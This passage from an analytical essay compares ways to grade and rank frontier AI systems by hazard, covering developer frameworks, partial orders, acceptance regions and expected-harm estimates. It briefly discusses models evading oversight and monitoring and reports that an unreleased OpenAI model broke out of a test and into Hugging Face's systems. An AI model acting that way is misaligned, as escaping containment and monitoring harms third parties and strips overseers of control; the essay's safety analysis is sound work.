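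Version 3.1 also added "Tracked Capability Levels", which are meant to catch significant but less than severe harm. The tracked level for CBRN is a lower step on the same scale as the critical level. The tracked level for misalignment covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, while the critical levels above it concern AI research. In principle, a model could reach a critical level for misalignment without reaching the tracked level, so even a single domain may contain more than one scale.

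Separate scales make it easy to add a hazard. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that Google introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google did not have to regrade models for biology or cyber attack. Hazards can also be removed. OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, which it judged did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research list, partly because it could not study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. A hazard missing from a profile is therefore ungraded, which is different from a grade of zero.

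The choice of hazards also affects which models can be ranked against each other. Adding a hazard can make two ranked models incomparable, if the lower one ranks higher on the new hazard, but it cannot make incomparable models comparable, because each still ranks above the other on at least one of the original hazards.

### Grades of actual models

OpenAI's system cards give two profiles under the same version of its framework. One is for ChatGPT agent (July 2025), which can operate a web browser and other tools, and the other is for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026).

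| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | High not reached | High not reached |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | High, as a precaution | High not reached |

GPT-5.3-Codex dominates ChatGPT agent on these grades because it matches the older model in two categories and is higher in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, which is higher than both. It dominates them as long as OpenAI also treats it as at least High in biology.

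This is an ordering of precautions, and the models' capabilities could be ordered differently. OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it had reached the High threshold. If ChatGPT agent had reached that threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex had not, the two might be incomparable in capability even though GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards.

Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reproduces part of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber attack but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had the same result, so the two models tie on this hazard, although Google found that the newer one had stronger cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that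 Google could not rule out several thresholds for Argon, a more recent model. Treating those thresholds as reached would make Argon look more dangerous than Google's tests had established.

Labels from different companies are not directly comparable. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can automate, while Google's refers to the harm that would follow, so a model could meet one threshold but not the other. The companies also handle uncertainty differently, so a model near a threshold might get a precautionary High from OpenAI and an alert from Google on much the same evidence.

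A label's meaning can also change within one company. In 2023, one way a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across all software projects. By 2025, doing so in many well-defended critical systems was enough. A model rated Critical under the newer definition might have been only High under the older one, so anyone comparing two models from different years has to apply the same version to both.

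### What the worst-case rule discards

A developer with full profiles can still use the worst-case rule to produce a single tier. Three hazards with levels from 0 to 2 give 27 possible profiles. Only (0,0,0) falls in the bottom tier. The seven profiles whose highest level is 1 fall in the middle tier, and the 19 with at least one 2 fall in the top tier.

| Overall tier | Profiles | Pairs within the tier | Pairs in which one profile dominates |
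|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 171 | 72 |

The last column counts the pairs that dominance ranks but the worst-case rule ties. Dominance ranks 189 of the 351 pairs, and the worst-case rule ties 84 of those (44 per cent), including A (2,0,0) and D (2,2,1). The rule also ranks 54 pairs that dominance leaves unranked, such as A and C (1,1,1). Ranking them requires the assumption that a 2 in any hazard outweighs a 1 in all three.

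As the list of hazards grows, a larger share of possible profiles falls in the top tier. With five hazards and three levels for each, 211 of 243 profiles, or 87 per cent, are in the top tier. A model that has reached level 2 in cyber attack can become much more dangerous in biology without any change in its overall tier. If the tier alone determined the safeguards, nothing would prompt the developer to add protection against biological misuse.

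The loss matters less when the developer keeps the profile and uses the highest grade for one narrow decision. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a High grade in any category could block a release, and the scorecard still showed which category had caused the block.

### Precedents from security certification

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, uses the same arrangement. Under FIPS 140-2 (2001), a laboratory gives a module separate ratings from 1 to 4 in areas such as physical security and secret key management. The overall rating is the lowest rating in any area that has levels. A higher level means more protection, so using the lowest rating is equivalent to using the highest level of danger.

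The lowest rating is a reasonable summary because an attacker can choose the weakest point. But a module rated 2 in every area gets the same overall rating as one rated 2 in a single area and 4 in the rest. The government's public list of validated modules therefore notes areas where a module's level differs from its overall rating. A buyer whose devices will sit in unguarded places can check physical security directly.

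The second precedent is a single scale that governments later split up. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, sorted computer systems into seven classes from D up to A1. Each class combined security functions, such as controls on who can read a file, with assurance, which is evidence that the functions work. A product with a few simple functions and excellent evidence did not fit well into any class. The top two classes already differed only in assurance, since A1 required no more functions than B3 but more rigorous proof of the design.

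The Common Criteria, an international standard that several governments developed in the 1990s to replace the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts, separates security functions from assurance. One part is a catalogue of functions from which the people specifying a product choose what it needs. Another sets out assurance requirements, grouped into seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, that require increasingly thorough evidence. A simple device can have a higher assurance level than a complex operating system with many more functions. Vendors have often advertised the assurance level alone, although it means little without the list of functions.

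AI developers could similarly give each cell of a profile two entries, one for the grade and one for the strength of the evidence behind it. "High, as a precaution" mixes a claim about capability with a claim about evidence, and a reader who sees only "High" cannot tell a demonstrated danger from a doubtful test result. Developers could still apply strict safeguards in both cases.

### Hazards that arise from combinations

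Separate levels can miss a danger that arises only when a model has two capabilities together. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards at level 2 in cyber attack or level 2 in autonomy. A model at level 1 in both needs no extra safeguards. But a model with moderate hacking skill that works unattended for days may do more damage than a more skilled one that needs instructions at every step.

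OpenAI warned in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact. Its 2025 framework gives the example of a model with High cyber capabilities that can also act on its own for long periods. Such a model might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The break-in required both hacking skill and the ability to act outside the test environment. A threshold for the combination might not have prevented it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The same mistake could have put the model below a combined threshold too.

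Defenders of separate levels can reply that a threshold can describe a whole scenario instead of a single skill. For example, it could require a model to break into a well-defended network and keep its access for a week without human direction. Evaluators then test whether the model can do all of that, so the result reflects any interaction between its capabilities. Google's method of starting from routes to severe harm tends to lead to thresholds of this kind. One of OpenAI's Critical cyber thresholds also describes a scenario, since it requires a model to attack well-defended targets with new methods, given only a broad goal.

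The reply works for scenarios that someone has thought of. Five capabilities can combine in ten pairs and ten groups of three, and each combination could cause harm in several ways, so a developer can test only a selection. Scenario thresholds also change what a grade means, since two models with equal hacking skill could get different cyber grades because one needs more supervision. Such grades help a developer decide when to add safeguards but are less useful for choosing which ones. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer may be able to reduce the danger by restricting its help with hacking or by limiting how long it runs unattended, and testing the two capabilities separately would help the developer choose between these safeguards.

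## The case for a partial order

Separate limits on single skills cannot express a rule about a combination, such as a ban on models that have moderate hacking skill and can work unattended for days. A regulator can write that rule by referring to a model's whole capability profile, without deciding whether cyber attack is worse than help with biology. Under a partial order, a classifier ranks one system above another only if the first system's profile dominates the second's. It reports every other pair as incomparable and states limits as sets of permitted profiles.

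Nobody seems to have published a full argument for classifying AI systems by hazard in this way. The closest is *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which argues that a single number cannot describe the social harm from language models, and prefers risk tiers and a partial ordering to a complete ranking. *SHARP* tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, graded the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

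However, they then merged the four grades. If the grades h₁ to h₄ each lie between 0 and 1, the merged score for an answer is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

An answer with grades (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and one with grades (0.75, 0, 0, 0) both score 0.75, although neither dominates the other. *SHARP* leaves two models unranked only when the margins of error on their merged results overlap, so more prompts might settle the order. More testing would not make A and B comparable.

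The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, also starts from several capabilities, but it recommends a ladder of tiers of increasing potential risk, based on what a system can do in three core areas. Most other work on partial orders provides methods, and applying them to AI hazards is an extrapolation.

### Comparing systems pair by pair

The classifier chooses the hazards, grades every system on each one, and then compares every pair of systems. Suppose we add a system F, with profile (1,0,0), to the four invented systems from earlier. F gives some help in biology and none in cyber attack or autonomous action. The five systems form ten pairs. D dominates the other four systems, and both A and C dominate F. The remaining four pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C, B and F) are incomparable.

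The classifier can then add F to the earlier diagram. The diagram doesn't need a line from D to F, because the lines through A and C already imply that relation. Mathematicians call this kind of drawing a Hasse diagram.

```
               D (2,2,1)
             /     |     \
            /      |      \
   A (2,0,0)   C (1,1,1)   B (0,2,0)
            \      |
             \     |
               F (1,0,0)
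```

The last step is to identify the systems that no other system dominates. Only D qualifies here, so an inspector with time for one system would start there. If D's developer withdrew it, nothing would dominate A, B or C, and the inspector would have three candidates for the next visit. A buyer looking for the least dangerous system would consider B and F, which dominate nothing.

With three hazards and three levels, dominance ranks 189 of the 351 pairs of profiles and leaves 162 incomparable. For one hazard, there are six ways to choose two levels so that the first is at least as high as the second, three with equal levels and three with different ones. For three hazards, there are therefore 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to choose two profiles so that the first is at least as high on every hazard. The two profiles are identical in 27 of these, which leaves the 189 ranked pairs.

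### Release rules without a ranking

A release decision requires comparing a system with a standard, not with other systems. The standard can be an acceptance region, the set of profiles that a regulator permits. A region has to meet one condition: if it contains a profile, it must also contain every profile which that profile dominates. It would be odd to permit a system at level 2 in biology and forbid an otherwise identical one at level 1.

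The condition lets a regulator define a region by listing only its highest profiles. Suppose a regulator will accept level 2 in biology only if autonomy is 0. It might reason that a model that answers questions about pathogens still needs a skilled person to do the work, while one that can also act alone might order materials and direct a laboratory. The highest permitted profiles are then (2,2,0) and (1,2,2), and a profile is acceptable if it equals or lies below either of them. A, B, C and F pass, and D, at (2,2,1), fails.

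No set of separate caps can express this rule. To admit both (2,2,0) and (1,2,2), a regulator would have to set all three caps at 2, which would admit every system, including D. Capping biology at 1 would exclude D but also A, which the regulator wanted to permit. Capping autonomy at 0 would exclude C.

The same kind of rule covers moderate hacking skill combined with moderate autonomy. A developer could waive extra safeguards for profiles at or below (1,1,0) or (1,0,1). A model at level 1 on all three hazards would then need the extra safeguards, although none of its grades is high.

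The table shows how many different rules each approach can express when every hazard has three levels. Each count includes the rule that permits nothing.

| Approach | What the regulator states | One hazard | Two hazards | Three hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ladder with the worst-case rule | The highest permitted level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Separate caps | A cap for each hazard | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Partial order | The highest permitted profiles | 4 | 20 | 980 |

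The 28 rules with separate caps are the 27 ways to choose three caps plus the rule that permits nothing. The 980 takes more work. Draw a grid with the biology levels down the side and the cyber levels along the top, and write in each cell how many autonomy levels the rule permits. For the rule above, the grid is:

| | Cyber 0 | Cyber 1 | Cyber 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Biology 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
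| Biology 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers add up to 21, the number of permitted profiles. The condition on regions means that the numbers never increase from left to right or from top to bottom. Every grid of this kind, with entries from 0 to 3, corresponds to exactly one acceptance region. Mathematicians call these grids plane partitions, and Percy MacMahon found a formula for counting them in the early twentieth century. For this size, the count is the product of (i + j + k − 1) / (i + j + k − 2) over all values of i, j and k from 1 to 3, which is 980.

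A developer can use different regions for different decisions. One region might cover models that can be released without biology filters, and another might cover models that can be released without extra monitoring for cyber attacks. Model A could fall outside the first region and model B outside the second, so each would get the safeguard it needs. *SHARP* contains a simpler version, in which a model is admissible if its merged score over its worst 5 per cent of answers is no higher than a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 4, five of the eleven models would qualify. Because this rule caps a single merged score, it cannot distinguish one combination of harms from another.

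The condition on regions can be challenged because a higher grade could make a system safer overall. For example, better hacking skill could help the developer find holes in its own safeguards. A regulator who thought this effect was large would have to grade the benefit separately or abandon the condition.

### Military secrets and chemical hazards

Armed forces have long used a partial order to control access to documents. In the American system, a document has a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and may also belong to compartments for particular subjects. A person can read it only if their clearance is at least as high as its level and covers all its compartments. A Secret document in a nuclear compartment and a Top Secret document with no compartment are therefore incomparable. Nobody has to decide which is more sensitive to control access, because each decision compares a reader with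 a document.

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes the mathematics of such labels. In a lattice, any two labels have a lowest label that is at or above both. A report that draws on both of those files should be Top Secret and in the nuclear compartment. Its information can pass only to places whose label is at least as high.

Hazard profiles form a lattice too. The lowest profile at or above both A (2,0,0) and B (0,2,0) is (2,2,0), so a product that gives users access to both models needs at least the safeguards for (2,2,0). It may need more, since the two models together might do things that neither can do alone. Similarly, harmless facts from separate documents can reveal a secret when someone combines them.

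The American fire safety standard NFPA 704 gives each chemical a profile of separate grades, with no overall grade. Its diamond-shaped sign shows grades from 0 to 4 for danger to health (blue), flammability (red) and instability (yellow). A white part holds symbols for special dangers, such as a W with a line through it for substances that react dangerously with water. Hydrogen is usually rated 0, 4 and 0, and ammonia 3, 1 and 0, so neither dominates the other. Firefighters need to know that hydrogen calls for control of ignition sources and that ammonia calls for breathing equipment, and a single combined number would hide both facts.

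Officials deciding which of many chemicals to investigate first need some kind of ranking. In *On Ranking Chemicals for Environmental Hazard* (1986), Halfon and Reggiani proposed using Hasse diagrams instead of an index that merges all of a chemical's properties. A substance that is more toxic and lasts longer than another goes above it. If one is more toxic and the other lasts longer, the diagram leaves them unranked relative to each other, and officials can see which properties conflict. Brüggemann and colleagues developed the method further and used it to rank sediments by a battery of tests.

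These precedents show that institutions can work with incomparable items for decades, at least when each decision concerns one item or requires only a shortlist. They are weaker evidence about grading AI models. Laboratories can measure the temperature at which a vapour ignites, and officials assign documents to compartments by decree, but evaluators have no comparably settled way to decide whether a model gives "some" or "serious" help with a cyber attack.

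### When tests give different results

A Hasse diagram needs one profile for each system, but a system may do well on one set of tests and badly on another. Machine learning researchers have developed several ways to keep the partial order while allowing for this variation.

One approach is to draw a separate partial order for each test and ask which is typical. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, did this for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They compared three optimisers on eight training tasks by two criteria, the best result within a fixed time and the time taken to reach a given result. On each task, one optimiser ranked above another if it was better on one criterion and no worse on the other.

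They then gave each of the eight partial orders a "depth" between 0 and 1, which measures how central it is. Depth is the weighted share of small groups of the observed orders that an order lies within, leaving out groups that add no information. An order lies within a group if it includes every comparison that all the group's orders share, and if each of its own comparisons appears in at least one of them. For example, if one task ranks only X above Y and another ranks only X above Z, an order with both comparisons lies within the pair.

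The most typical order had a depth of 0.65. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*. On that task, the simplest optimiser beat two improved versions of itself. Rodemann and Blocher suggest that the benchmark's designers could drop the task if they care only about modern networks.

Their second experiment showed much less agreement. With 11 optimisers on 21 mathematical test problems, depth ranged only from 0.11 to 0.21, so no order was typical. In a further analysis using problems of six sizes, the three most central orders had the same four optimisers as the worst but shared no ranking among the other seven. An earlier study had ranked all eleven from first to last, and Rodemann and Blocher doubt that such a ranking is reasonable.

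Evaluators of AI hazards could apply the method to expert panels instead of training tasks. If eight panels graded the same models, depth would show whether the panels broadly agreed and which one was unusual. An unusual panel might still be right, perhaps because only it had access to classified information.

Another approach, stochastic dominance, treats a system's profile as a probability distribution. One system dominates another if their results can be paired so that the first is at least as high on every measure in every pair. This can reveal differences that don't show up in separate averages. Suppose system X reaches level 1 in both cyber attack and autonomy on half of its trials and level 0 in both on the rest. System Y reaches level 1 in exactly one of them on every trial, each half the time. X and Y have the same average on each hazard, but neither dominates the other, because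 only X ever reaches level 1 in both at once and only Y always reaches it in at least one.

In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) tested a version that tolerates small violations. Their violation ratio is 0 when the first model fully dominates the second and close to 1 when the reverse is true. They ordered 12 language models using nine measures of text quality, then compared the result with an order based on ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers. Their order was closer to ChatGPT's than those from two methods that merged the nine measures first. They think this is because their method accounts for how the measures vary together.

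The experiment supports comparing measures jointly, but it does not show that leaving models unranked is useful, because Rioux and colleagues combined the results of their pairwise tests into a complete ranking. To decide whether a violation is small enough to tolerate, their formula adds up shortfalls across all the measures, which assumes that shortfalls on different measures can be compared. For hazards, that would mean comparing biology with cyber attack, which a partial order avoids.

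Generalised stochastic dominance makes weaker assumptions. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) defines X as dominating Y if X's expected score is at least as high as Y's under every scoring scheme that fits what the analyst knows about the order of outcomes and the size of the gaps between them. An analyst who knows nothing about the gaps can still use it. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) uses the method to compare human writing and five automatic ways of choosing a model's words. The result is a "front" of options that no other option dominates, and it usually contains more than one. For hazards, the front would list the systems that might be the most dangerous, depending on how one weighs the hazards.

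### Ordering the states of one machine

Engineers also use partial orders to compare the states of a single machine. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives each risk factor of an autonomous machine three phases: inactive, active and mitigated. For a self-driving car, worn brakes are an active risk, which the car can mitigate by pulling over. Active is worse than either of the other phases, but inactive and mitigated have no fixed order. One state is at least as safe as another if its phase is at least as good for every factor. A car with worn brakes that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front is therefore incomparable with a car that has sound brakes but follows too closely.

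Gleirscher calls this a mitigation order and also defines a looser version that ignores any factor whose two phases have no order. The looser version ranks more states because it treats phases that cannot be compared as if the difference between them did not matter. This would be unsafe for AI hazards if an ignored factor were serious.

In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) apply a partial order to a robot's safety constraints, so that some take priority over others and some are incomparable. They report that robots coped better with this approach in navigation, object handling and driving tasks than with methods that enforce all the constraints uniformly. This is evidence that leaving some priorities open can help a controller, though the paper orders constraints rather than whole systems.

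A list of attributes does not always give a partial order. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six kinds of catastrophe on seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it comes from one AI agent or several, and whether it follows directly or as a later consequence. Most of these dimensions are unranked categories. Intended harm, for example, is neither higher nor lower than accidental harm, so dominance cannot be used to compare them. The categories can still guide the choice of safeguards, because each calls for different ones. Chin suggests customer checks for deliberate misuse, for example, and analysis of past failures for accidents.

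### Objections

A regulator who can choose among 980 rules may find it hard to defend one of them. The number of possible rules grows quickly as hazards are added. With five hazards and only two levels each, a single ladder with the worst-case rule offers 3 rules, separate caps offer 33, and acceptance regions offer 7,581. The Matrix model has the same weakness.

Part of the reply is that the regulator needs only one rule and can state it briefly. With three hazards and three levels, no region has more than seven highest permitted profiles. Of the 980 regions, the 27 with exactly one are the ordinary caps. Another 162 have exactly two, one region for each incomparable pair of profiles. A regulator could start with caps and add a second profile only when there is evidence about a particular combination, as in the rule on biology and autonomy. This keeps most of the simplicity of caps, but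 the political difficulty remains. Companies can lobby over every extra profile, and two countries are less likely to choose the same region than the same level on a ladder.

Critics can also say that a partial order leaves too many pairs unranked. With three levels, the unranked share of possible pairs is 46 per cent for three hazards and 74 per cent for five. More detailed grading increases the share, which reaches 58 per cent with three hazards and five levels, as on the chemical hazard sign. The order does not help an official who has one inspector to send to either A or B.

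The share may be smaller among actual systems, and a related use of dominance offers weak evidence for this. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a training method that compares eight answers to the same coding problem by their test results. In at most about 1 per cent of groups, the answers differed but none dominated another. This shows only that dominance usually ranked at least one pair in a group, and coding tests may overlap much more than tests for biology and cyber attack. *DeepSight* (2026) found that none of 14 models came first on more than two dimensions in safety tests.

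When an official needs a complete ranking, the partial order can limit the choice to its linear extensions, which are the complete rankings without ties that keep every verdict of the partial order. Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that at least one always exists, and *Playing it Safe* (2023) uses this theorem in a study of choices under risk. The verdicts shared by all linear extensions are exactly those of the partial order, so an official can see which parts of a ranking follow from the grades and which parts someone has added.

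Ranking systems by their average position over all the linear extensions can make their relative ranks depend on which other systems are listed. With A, B, C and D, there are six extensions. D is always first, and A, B and C all have an average position of 3. If F is added, it must come below both A and C but can be on either side of B. There are now eight extensions, in which A and C have an average position of about 2.9 and B has 3.5. A and C now rank above B, although there is no new information about any of the three, only a harmless system on the list that happens to resemble A and C more than B.

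Other ways of averaging ranks have the same defect. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by average position on three measures, including accuracy and running time, and added one more model. In 44 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. Adding a model never reverses a dominance ordering, because whether one profile dominates another depends only on those two profiles.

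Averaging is also slow for long lists. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, note that counting linear extensions belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution, but is feasible for up to about 40 items. That is probably enough for the leading AI models in any one year. A more serious problem is that averaging treats every extension as equally plausible, which the grades give no reason to do.

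The results also depend on which hazards are listed, and a developer could exploit this. A dominates F because A's biology grade is 2 and F's is 1. Suppose evaluators split biology into help with known pathogens and help with new ones. If A scores 2 and 0 on these while F scores 0 and 1, the two become incomparable. A's developer would have a reason to ask for the split, which removes an unfavourable comparison without making the model safer. Rodemann and Blocher found a milder version of this problem when they checked a claim that a new algorithm was inferior to one rival on only two of 13 test problems. When they compared the algorithms at four stages of each run, other rivals were ahead of it at some stages. They add that using eight criteria instead of four would have left more pairs incomparable.

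A complete ranking also depends on the list of hazards. After the same split, the sum of levels would count biology twice, and a reader could not tell from the totals alone. With an incomparable pair, the reader at least has a reason to ask which hazard is responsible. Acceptance regions are less affected, since a regulator who adds a hazard can keep the existing limits and decide only what to permit on the new one. None of these approaches helps with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Gleirscher likewise notes that a risk model for machines covers only the risks that someone has identified and cannot establish "absolute safety".

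## The case for expected harm in a common unit

A developer can make two systems incomparable by splitting biology into two hazards, without making either system safer. Supporters of expected harm would say this is possible because the grades describe what systems can do and leave out what people are likely to suffer. Help with pathogens and help with hacking have no common scale, but the deaths they lead to can be counted together, whether people die in an epidemic or in a hospital whose computers have failed. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, express the results in one unit and add them up. The totals rank the systems and stay the same when a hazard is split in two.

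To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that releasing A, the biology specialist, would lead to 40 extra attempts at a biological attack a year, of which 0.5 per cent would succeed, and that each successful attack would kill 500 people. Releasing B, the cyber specialist, would lead to 2,000 extra attacks a year on hospitals and other essential services, of which 1 per cent would succeed, each killing two people.

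- A: 40 × 0.005 × 500 = 100 expected deaths a year
- B: 2,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 40 expected deaths a year

A is more dangerous by this measure, although the two capability profiles are incomparable. Expected harm also depends on access. If A's developer let only vetted laboratories use it and the number of attempts fell to 10, the expected deaths from A would fall to 25 and A would rank below B.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

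Regulators in other industries already set limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Rocket launches are a closer precedent. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now offset a higher risk from debris with a lower risk from toxic gas.

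Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. If the limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons use the same unit, the regulator can set them at the same level. Developers who set capability thresholds without estimating the likelihood and severity of harm may unknowingly accept far more risk in one domain than in another.

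A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold in three steps:

1. Choose the most harm it will accept.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the events that lead from a capability to harm.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated harm reaches the limit.

With the invented figures for A, expected deaths a year are 20,000 (40 × 500) times the success rate. If the limit is 50 deaths a year, the success rate must stay at or below 0.25 per cent. Evaluators then look for the test result that corresponds to this rate and make it the capability threshold. A safeguard that halved the number of attempts would double the permitted success rate.

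The hard part is matching test results to success rates. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, give expected harm a larger role. They would use it to sort systems into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and fix the safeguards for each tier in advance. One version would let a developer choose the cheapest safeguards that bring its system down to an acceptable tier. Each tier would also have a safety buffer, so that a measurement error is less likely to put a dangerous system in too low a tier.

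Anyone who sets the boundaries of such tiers also has to decide how much worse some harms are than others. In one illustration, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the insignificant harm and a 5 per cent chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. A single limit on expected harm fits all four judgements only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one.

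Caputo and colleagues think cyber attack suits this approach because there are good records of past incidents. For harms that nobody can quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario has come true, or by capabilities if even that is impossible. This is sensible, but it gives up the common unit. A scenario that has half come true does not correspond to a number of deaths, so an analyst cannot compare it with a tier for cyber attack.

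### Estimates for cyber attack and biology

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out common thresholds for all developers. For each route to harm they use the formula

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the results with and without it, added up over all the routes.

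For cyber attack, they start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate what a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it online. For phishing, they assume the model would add 16 million attempts to the existing 80 million, an increase of 20 per cent. If 12 per cent of the added attempts succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, the extra harm is $19.2 billion. The extra harm from all ten kinds of attack comes to $67.9 billion.

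| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year | Range, if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
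| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount from SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. They treat it only as a rough reference because the law refers to damage from a single incident. The main strength of expected harm is that it reflects how a model is released. In the table, the same model can be hundreds of times more dangerous under one form of release than under another. However, Anterola and colleagues assume the effect of each form of release, and they leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

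Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes that need little skill. By the same calculation, a model that could not complete a complex attack on a company network would still add about $49.9 billion. A limit of $1 billion would therefore apply to models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

Under the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber attack, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget. This trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier models they list never did. To avoid acting on a fluke, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, one success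 is enough, so the trigger amounts to a capability threshold.

For biology, they measure harm in casualties, which an analyst can convert into dollars using the value that governments place on preventing a death. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each stage. A knowledgeable model may therefore add little risk. If it raises the chance of success in planning from 50 to 100 per cent, the chance of a complete attack only doubles, and may still be tiny. But doubling the chances at three stages makes a complete attack eight times as likely. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation may be weakening the practical barriers that now limit the risk.

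Anterola and colleagues give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm from each success, and say that the evidence cannot yet support a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are almost absent from the modern record, so researchers have nothing to check their estimates against. They can therefore roughly estimate the danger from B but not from A, so their method does not yet rank the two.

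### A threshold for the speed of progress

They treat automated AI research differently. A model would cross the threshold if it sped AI progress up to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This is close to thresholds developers have already accepted. OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up for "several months", and three months at that speed bring fifteen months' progress, twelve more than usual. Anthropic's is a doubled rate, which also brings twelve extra months of progress over a year.

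Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before the company published its results for Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. This was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, and Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

They did not use expected harm here because automated AI research has no precedent, and they think modeling how it would lead to harm is not yet feasible. They expect faster progress to worsen other risks, since defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model. If so, automated research affects the number, success and severity of future attacks, so an analyst cannot add it to the total as a separate amount.

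This is a problem for the claim that a ranking follows once everyone grades harm. Under this scheme, a model would have a dollar figure for cyber attack, a casualty figure for biology if anyone can produce one, and a multiple of the usual rate of progress. The first two can share a unit but the third can't, so a model that is worse on the first two and better on the third still can't be ranked against its rival. Supporters could reply that analysts should forecast the effects of faster progress and estimate the harm from them. Analysts would then need to predict future models and how well society would defend itself against them, which is harder than producing the biology estimate that is still missing.

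### Updating estimates with Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise developers' current cyber thresholds for treating risk as yes-or-no and for using vague words such as "meaningful". They recommend another way to estimate risk, using Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others, and each quantity has a probability for each value it might take.

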